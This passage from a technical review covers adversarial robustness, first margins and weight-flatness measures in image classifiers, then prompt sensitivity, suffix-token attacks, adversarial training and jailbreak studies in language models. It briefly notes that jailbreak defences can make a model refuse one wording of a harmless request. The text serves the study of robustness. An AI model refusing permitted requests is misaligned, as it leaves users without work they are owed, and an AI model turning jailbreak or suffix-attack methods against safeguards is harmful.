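Score margins are hard to compare between networks because the scale of the scores differs, but within one network the scale is the same for every image. Ngnawé and colleagues prove that if the score margin and the distance to the boundary rank all images identically, then for every budget there is a threshold on the score margin that separates the images an attacker can flip from those he can't. The converse also holds. They also note that a small Lipschitz constant does not guarantee identical rankings. A network with L = 1 can give a score margin of 0.2 to an image 0.3 from the boundary, and a score margin of 0.1 to an image 0.5 from the boundary. Both margins satisfy the Lipschitz condition, but they rank the two images in the wrong order.

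Finding the threshold still requires some attacks. They report that attacking a small part of the test set was enough to estimate robust accuracy on the whole set for the networks where the ranking holds. To check the distances, they compared accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255 to the share of images that were correctly classified and had an estimated input margin above 8/255. The two differed by 1.3 percentage points on average on CIFAR-10.

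### From rank to number

A τ of −0.40 describes how two measures order the networks. Kim and colleagues also tried to predict the value of each target by linear regression on the better-fitted networks. Each regression included the average loss on attacked training images and one other measure. R² is the share of the variation between networks that the regression accounts for.

| Added measure | R² for the robust gap | R² for test robust accuracy |
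|---|---|---|
| Inverse square of the 10th-percentile margin, attacked images | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| Local Lipschitz constant | 0.87 | 0.16 |
| KL divergence, clean to attacked | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| Norm of the loss gradient | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Average margin, attacked images | 0.91 | 0.24 |
| Weight-noise tolerance, attacked images | 0.89 | 0.48 |

The last measure is the amount of random noise one can add to the weights before the error on attacked images rises by 0.1. It measures flatness, and it had the highest R² for robust accuracy.

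Adding a variable can't lower R² in such a fit, so the loss alone accounts for at most 86% of the variation in the gap and at most 4% of the variation in test robust accuracy. This difference probably arises partly because the gap includes training accuracy under attack, which the loss on the same attacked images almost measures, and partly because test robust accuracy peaks at a medium loss, a pattern that a straight line can't fit.

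For the gap the prediction is usable. The best pair of measures gives

gap ≈ 57.3 − 23.9 × (average loss on attacked images) − 514 × (loss-gradient norm).

A network with a loss of 0.5 and a gradient norm of 0.02 has a predicted gap of about 35 points, while a network with a loss of 1.0 and a gradient norm of 0.04 has one of about 13 points. This formula reaches a τ of 0.81 when ranking the networks it was fitted to. The same two measures reached an average τ of 0.77 on networks held out of the fit.

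The local constant leaves more than four fifths of the variation in test robust accuracy unexplained. Removing the networks with almost no robustness probably increases the unexplained share, because those networks are the easiest to tell apart from the rest. The measures can be used to detect a network with no robustness, but they are much less reliable for ranking two reasonably good networks.

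### One budget and one attack

Kim and colleagues note that their study is limited to ResNets, CIFAR-10, one ℓ∞ budget and PGD. To see how far the results generalize, they computed the measures on more than 100 RobustBench models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, including transformers and networks trained on generated images. The loss and the average margin, on clean or attacked images, and the norm of the loss gradient kept an absolute τ of at least 0.25 with the robust gap on all three datasets. This check again used the gap as the target, so it did not directly test how well the measures predict robust accuracy.

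They chose their attack mostly to save computation. AutoAttack took ten minutes per batch of images on the largest architecture, and they estimate that running it on all the networks would have taken six graphics cards at least a year. They computed the gap with both attacks on 30 RobustBench models, and the two values lay almost on a straight line for all but two of them. One of the exceptions was a network trained with MMA, a method that enlarges input margins directly. An MMA network was also one of the two on which the score margin ranked images poorly in Ngnawé and colleagues' study.

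PGD is a particular worry here because the local Lipschitz constant, the KL divergence and boundary thickness are also computed with PGD searches. If a network masks its gradients, PGD underestimates both its sensitivity and its robust error, so the correlation between them looks stronger than it is. Comparing PGD-based stability with AutoAttack accuracy on all 1,344 networks would remove this problem. Researchers have been slow to move away from PGD. For example, *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) evaluates accuracy with AutoAttack but still measures the robust gap with ten-step PGD by default.

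Later work covers parts of the missing comparison. *RDI* (2025) proposes a score computed from statistics of a model's features, without running an attack, and finds that it rises with accuracy under attack on five image datasets. *Auto-ART* (2026) compared this score with accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 on ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench. It obtained a τ of 0.82, far better than any measure in Kim and colleagues' table, which means the score put about 41 of the 45 pairs of models in the right order. But ten models from the top of one leaderboard are a narrow sample, and the reported interval of 0.71 to 0.93 comes from counting each model five times, with different random seeds. The score also doesn't measure input stability, so its success would not show that stability values predict robust error.

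A measure that predicts robust accuracy well at one budget may not do so at another. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared models' robust accuracy at three budgets with their scores on many benchmarks of similarity to human vision and of ordinary performance. Some of the correlations changed considerably as the budget grew. None of those benchmarks measures stability, but nothing suggests that stability measures would behave differently. Two models with the same average margin can rank in one order at a small budget and in the opposite order at a large one, as in the example at the start, so a single stability value can't predict both rankings.

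The choice of models also matters, because a large attack budget leaves too little difference in accuracy among networks without robust training for a stability measure to predict. The image-classification study *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) avoided AutoAttack for its main results because nearly every such model fell below 10% accuracy.

### Flatness in the weights

A competing explanation of robust accuracy relies on a different kind of stability, which is how little the loss changes when the weights change while the images stay fixed. Training finds weights that suit the training images, and the weights that would suit new images lie somewhere nearby. If the loss surface is flat around the trained weights, this difference in weights raises the loss on new images only slightly.

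Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, measured this for the robust loss. They added random noise to the weights of each layer, up to half the length of that layer's weights, and attacked the images anew. Their flatness value is

average robust loss with noisy weights − robust loss with the original weights,

so a low value means a flat surface. Scaling the noise to each layer matters because one can often rescale the weights of a network without changing its answers. The largest curvature of the loss, which lacks this correction, went from 1,990 to 505 when they scaled up the same network and to 7,936 when they scaled it down.

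Across all their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, flatness and robust loss on test images had a correlation of 0.85. Measuring the worst change of weights instead of the average one gave 0.54. For some of the variants, with robust error under AutoAttack on 1,000 test images:

| Training variant | Flatness value | Robust error, training images | Robust error, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
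| Extra unlabelled images | 0.32 | 43.2% | 48.9% |
| AWP | 0.35 | 43.1% | 54.3% |
| TRADES | 0.57 | 15.8% | 56.7% |
| Entropy-SGD | 0.28 | 46.1% | 58.6% |
| SiLU activation | 1.71 | 5.6% | 60.0% |
| Label smoothing | 0.65 | 8.0% | 61.2% |
| Plain adversarial training | 1.21 | 10.7% | 62.8% |

Entropy-SGD, an optimiser designed to find flat regions, found the flattest one but ranked in the middle of the list. Over all 19 variants for which Stutz and colleagues give both values, τ between flatness and robust test error is 0.49, only slightly stronger than the link between Kim and colleagues' stability measures and robust accuracy. The correlation of 0.85 is higher partly because it is with the loss, not the error rate. A network that guesses among ten classes has a loss of 2.3, and above that level a lower loss mostly means less confidence in wrong answers, which hardly changes the error rate.

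Kim and colleagues included the same flatness value in their comparison, computed on training images. Flatter networks had higher test robust accuracy, with an absolute τ of 0.42, about the same as for the local Lipschitz constant. They also had somewhat larger robust gaps, the opposite of what Stutz and colleagues found, but this correlation fell to an absolute τ of 0.15 when weakly fitted networks were excluded. The disagreement may be explained by the different sets of networks. Stutz and colleagues studied only adversarially trained networks, whereas a quarter of Kim and colleagues' training methods involve no attack, and the resulting networks have almost no robust gap. Kim and colleagues also measured sharpness as the rise in loss after one harmful step in the weights. By this measure, among well-fitted networks trained without early stopping, sharper networks had smaller gaps.

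Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, also found that regularised networks often end up in sharper regions, where they can be more accurate and robust. They conclude that the right amount of sharpness depends on the function a network has to learn.

Theory gives one reason why flatness can mislead. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, derived the sharpness of the loss in the last layer for a single image. It equals

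‖w‖² · Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) · ‖φ‖²,

where w are the last layer's weights, pⱼ are the class probabilities and φ is the list of activations that enters the layer. The middle factor is the one that made softmax Jacobians hard to interpret, because it is small whenever the network is confident, rightly or wrongly.

From this they prove that flatness at an image guarantees a limited change in loss only within some distance of it. They also followed images during attacks and found that an attack typically moved an image out of a sharp region into a much flatter one, where the network was confident and wrong. Flatness measured at such an image would be falsely reassuring.

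Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index*, combine flatness with the size of the weights. Their index is

WCI = Σₖ √(‖Wₖ‖² · Tr(Hₖ)),

where Wₖ is the weight matrix of layer k, ‖Wₖ‖ is its Frobenius norm and Tr(Hₖ) is the total curvature of the robust loss with respect to those weights. It comes from a bound on the robust gap in which each layer contributes two terms. With random noise of variance σ² on the layer's weights, the first is ‖Wₖ‖²/(2λσ²), where λ is a constant of the bound, and the second is Tr(Hₖ)σ². More noise shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The sum is smallest where the two are equal, and its value there is √(2/λ) · √(‖Wₖ‖² · Tr(Hₖ)). Doubling a layer's weights in a way that leaves the network's answers unchanged divides the curvature by four, so the index stays the same.

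Xu and Zhang drop another term from the bound because, they argue, it shrinks along with the others, so the index is a guide to the gap but no longer a limit on it. They tested the index by training a ResNet-18 on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and in all three runs it rose together with the robust gap as overfitting set in. These experiments did not test the index in Kim and colleagues' comparison, where ranking 1,344 different networks is harder than following one through training. The index also fluctuates a good deal, for reasons Xu and Zhang don't know, and the curvature takes a lot of computation.

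They then adjusted the learning rate during training whenever the index passed a threshold. On CIFAR-10 the final network had a robust accuracy of 53.0%, against 46.4% with the standard schedule. The network trained with the standard schedule had also peaked at 53.0% before it overfitted, so stopping early would have gained about as much.

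## Language models: prompt sensitivity and attacks of a given budget

Most of the evidence so far comes from image classifiers, whose inputs can change by arbitrarily small amounts. A language model continues a piece of text called the prompt, which it reads as a sequence of tokens. Tokens are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, so the smallest possible change to a prompt is one token.

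Distance between prompts has no single natural measure either. Adding "not" to a question reverses its meaning, while a paraphrase can change nearly every word and preserve it. The number of edited tokens is therefore a poor guide to whether the correct answer has changed, and researchers have to check truth proximity separately for each kind of edit.

Researchers limit the number of tokens an attacker may add or change, the number of attempts, or the computing power. A token limit defines a set of allowed changes, so robust error has the same meaning as before. The set can be huge, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives about 10⁴⁷ ways to add ten tokens to the end of a prompt. Limits on attempts and computing power restrict the search through that set, so the error measured under them is a lower bound on robust error.

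### Why self-attention has no global Lipschitz constant

A language model's first layer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and the rest of the model is a continuous function of these vectors. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that the standard form of self-attention, the central operation in most language models, has no global Lipschitz constant. This makes it harder to compute a Lipschitz certificate for changes to the vectors.

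Self-attention replaces each vector with a weighted average of all the vectors in the sequence. In the simplest case, each vector is a single number xᵢ, and the output at position i is

fᵢ = Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ xⱼ, with Pᵢⱼ = exp(a xᵢ xⱼ) / Σₖ exp(a xᵢ xₖ),

where a is a learned number. At xᵢ = 0, all N weights equal 1/N, and the derivative of fᵢ with respect to xᵢ is

a · (variance of x₁, …, x_N) + 1/N.

This slope has no upper limit because the other inputs can be arbitrarily far apart. For example, with a = 1 and inputs 0, 100 and −100, the first output is 0. If the first input moves to 0.01, the weights on 100 and −100 become 0.67 and 0.09, and the first output rises to 57.5.

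If the inputs are bounded, dot-product self-attention has a finite Lipschitz constant that depends on their range. According to Luo and colleagues, the bound on this constant also grows with sequence length. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih propose a version that computes the attention weights from distances between vectors. Its constant is finite even for unbounded inputs, but their upper bound in ℓ2 still grows roughly as √N log N for N tokens. A certificate for text would also need a radius larger than the distance between two tokens' vectors, since an attacker can't make a smaller change.

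### Accuracy under different formats and wordings

Most studies of language models measure stability by changing the prompt and comparing the answers. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting, such as spacing, capital letters and the separator after a label like "Passage". They tried ten random formats on each of 53 tasks and, for each task, subtracted the lowest accuracy from the highest. The median difference was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, with LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions were still sensitive.

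The difference in accuracy between prompt formats is only a lower bound on instability. When the format changes, some questions go from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, and these changes offset each other in the accuracy.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, counted the individual flips for 13 models on factual questions and mathematics problems. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and the team discarded any that shared at least 80% of their words with the original. GPT-4.1-mini and a second model, which judges whether one sentence implies another, then checked that the meaning had not changed. Human reviewers judged 92–98% of about 1,250 pairs equivalent. The 13 models answered without random sampling, so differences between answers came from the wording.

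Average accuracy usually moved by less than five points, but many individual answers changed. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Qwen 3 1.7B scored 16.9% both on the original wording and by majority vote over all versions of each question, but the two results disagreed on 23% of the questions.

The inequality between the three error rates also applies when the allowed changes are the paraphrases. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen 3 32B got 5.8% of the original problems wrong, and its results differed between versions for 16.5% of problems. An attacker who could choose only among these paraphrases would therefore raise its error to between 16.5% and 22.3%.

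### Whether more consistent models are more accurate

The published results of Faghih and colleagues also show whether consistency and accuracy are correlated. A model's mismatch rate is the share of questions on which its result for the original wording differs from its majority result. The table gives Kendall's τ between this rate and accuracy on the original wording, over all 78 pairs of models. A negative τ means more accurate models tend to be more consistent.

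| Benchmark | τ | Pairs in which the more accurate model is more consistent |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | −0.86 | 72 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | −0.82 | 71 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | −0.73 | 67 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 0.10 | 35 |

The link in the first three rows is partly arithmetic. The two results can differ only if at least one is wrong, so the mismatch rate cannot exceed the sum of the two error rates. For GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, that sum is 12.4% and the mismatch rate is 3.1%.

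The link between consistency and accuracy disappears on SimpleQA because some models were consistent without knowing the answers. Qwen 2.5 7B and LLaMA-3.1 8B had the lowest mismatch rates, 1.8% and 2.6%, but their accuracies were below 1%. Both declined to answer more than 95% of the time on a subset of the questions.

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, found a similar pattern in 34 models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, with five paraphrases per question. The correlation between accuracy and the share of questions a model answered consistently was 0.79 among models with more than 15 billion parameters and −0.51 among smaller models. On each benchmark, four of the weakest models had identical accuracy, between 22% and 27%, which would happen if they always picked the same option number.

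Size alone is a poor predictor of stability among small models. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) compared ten models with 1 to 7.6 billion parameters. The rank correlation between size and the difference between best and worst accuracy ranged from −0.24 to 0.47 across five benchmarks, and none of the values was statistically significant.

They also found that a model can appear unstable because of how its answers are scored. When a prompt asked for reasoning before the answer, but the scoring program read only the first character of the reply, average accuracy on a science benchmark fell from 80% to 14%. When the same replies were scored properly, accuracy was between 76% and 81%. *Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) found that the effects of prompt changes were smaller, and mostly not significant, when models could answer freely instead of with a single token.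 Faghih and colleagues let their models answer freely, so this problem doesn't explain the flips they found.

### Harmless edits in stronger models

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested two commercial models released in 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and six models with public weights. They made edits that leave the correct answer unchanged, and people and a language model checked samples of the edits. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, to the most harmful edit of each type, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

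| Model | Typos, spacing and other word edits | Extra characters around the prompt | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

A model that is stable against one kind of edit may not be stable against another. Of the eight models, GPT-5 lost the least accuracy to extra characters and the most to paraphrases. When Claude Opus 4.5 reasoned step by step, its average accuracy loss across three kinds of word edit fell only slightly, from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

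In *Brittlebench*, a single edit changed the ranking of the six public models in 63% of cases, whereas Lunardi and colleagues found that paraphrasing left rankings almost intact, with a τ above 0.9. The results are compatible because their 34 models had average accuracies from 24% to 87%, a range wide enough that few could swap places, and because paraphrases were among the mildest edits in *Brittlebench*.

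Romanou and colleagues also calculate how much of the variation in a model's results comes from wording. If the model answers question i correctly in a share pᵢ of its versions, then

total variance = variance of pᵢ across questions + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

The second term comes from changes between versions of the same question. It made up about half the total for most of the public models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones.

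The share of variance in correctness that comes from wording is hard to compare between models. Suppose that, for 5% of questions, two models each answer correctly under only half of the wordings. If one model always gets the other questions right, wording accounts for 51% of its variance. If the other model always gets 50% of questions right and 45% wrong, wording accounts for only 5%, although both models are equally sensitive to wording.

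### Attack success and computing power

Unlike these studies, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) searches for the most harmful change to each prompt, using attacks that add 10 or 25 tokens to the end. One attack draws the tokens at random, and two others search for tokens that raise the model's loss. The attacker's budget therefore has two parts, the number of tokens and the computing power for the search.

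The team trained classifiers from two families of language models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). Pythia had six tasks:

- detecting spam
- judging whether a film review is positive
- picking the more helpful of two replies by an assistant
- picking the less harmful of two replies
- checking whether two passwords match
- comparing the lengths of two words

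The team tested Qwen2.5 on the first four tasks and on whether it refuses harmful requests. In the last two Pythia tasks, the prompt includes an instruction to ignore any text after the passwords or words, so the added tokens cannot change the correct answer. For the other tasks, the team checked a sample by hand.

An attack's success rate is the share of initially correct answers that it turns wrong. A classifier with test error R and attack success rate A has a measured robust error of R + (1 − R)A. If A = 20%, the robust error is about 21% for a spam classifier with 1% test error and about 51% for a helpfulness classifier with 39% test error.

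Without adversarial training, larger models were more robust only on some tasks. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On word length, model size made no difference. These results fit the law of robustness, under which more parameters make a stable fit possible but do not guarantee it. In the refusal test, larger models were consistently harder to attack, which Howe and colleagues attribute to the safety training those models had received.

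Attack success rose smoothly with the attacker's computing power for every model size, with no clear boundary between safe and unsafe models. Larger Pythia models needed more search steps to reach the same success rate, but the Qwen2.5 models all needed about the same number.

### Adversarial training on text

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers in rounds, each time adding 200 new examples attacked against the current model. On several tasks, attack success fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and further training brought it below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation. Accuracy on unaltered text usually stayed the same or improved, whereas adversarial training on CIFAR-10 usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images by about ten points.

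Against the Pythia spam classifiers, an attack that used a millionth of the model's pretraining computation on each example succeeded half the time before adversarial training and less than 10% of the time after it. The adversarial training used as much computation as ten such attacks.

Howe and colleagues compare attack and defence by finding how much computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate. On logarithmic axes, this amount rises with the defender's computation along a line with a slope s below 1, so doubling the defender's computation multiplies the attacker's by 2^s, which is about 1.4 if s is 0.5. If both sides double their computation, attack success rises. The lines for larger models lie higher, so defence could eventually take less computation than attack, but this extrapolates from models with at most 12 billion parameters.

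The position of the added tokens also matters. Classifiers trained against tokens at the end of the prompt partly resisted tokens inserted 90% of the way through, and larger models did better. No model reliably resisted tokens at the beginning. Training against random tokens gave small models some protection against the strongest search attack, but gave larger models little. Similarly, training image classifiers on weak noise gives almost no protection against worst-case changes.

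Later studies mostly concern jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found a rank correlation of −0.64 between model size and attack success, but with only seven models it was not statistically significant. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested three Anthropic models, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, on 7,826 harmful requests. All three resisted most attacks, but sustained automated attempts still succeeded, and newer versions were not always more robust.

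### Consistency and attack success in the same models

A search of the literature from 2025 and 2026 found no study that measured both sensitivity to harmless rewording and attack success on the same language models and reported the correlation between them. Howe and colleagues measured the success of attacks using random tokens and attacks using optimised tokens on the same classifiers, but compared only how each varies with model size.

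The closest study is Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024), *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*. It compared performance on deliberately altered text with performance on unfamiliar kinds of text, such as product reviews and medical cases. The relationship was roughly flat for Llama 2 7B, negative for Llama 2 13B and positive for Mixtral 8x7B. Each result comes from a line fitted to a few combinations of dataset and defence within one model, so the study doesn't show whether models that do well on one measure also do well on the other.

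*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compared models trained on 25 different mixtures of data. Models that were more accurate on ten ordinary benchmarks tended to be less vulnerable to attack on average. The correlation was −0.41, so accuracy accounts for about a sixth of the variation in vulnerability.

Training experiments suggest that one kind of stability reduces attack success. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, trained models to respond to a prompt containing jailbreak text as they would to the same prompt without it. This made jailbreaks less successful, and matching the models' written responses worked better than matching their internal activations. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) uses a similar method, with 100 harmful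 requests and their jailbreak versions as training data.

Both methods train on jailbreak text, so they resemble adversarial training more than training on harmless paraphrases. They do not show whether a model that gives the same answer to five wordings of a mathematics problem is also harder to jailbreak. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) reports that evaluations of jailbreak defences rarely test whether a defended model responds consistently to different wordings. A defence can block most attacks and still make a model refuse one wording of a harmless request while answering another.
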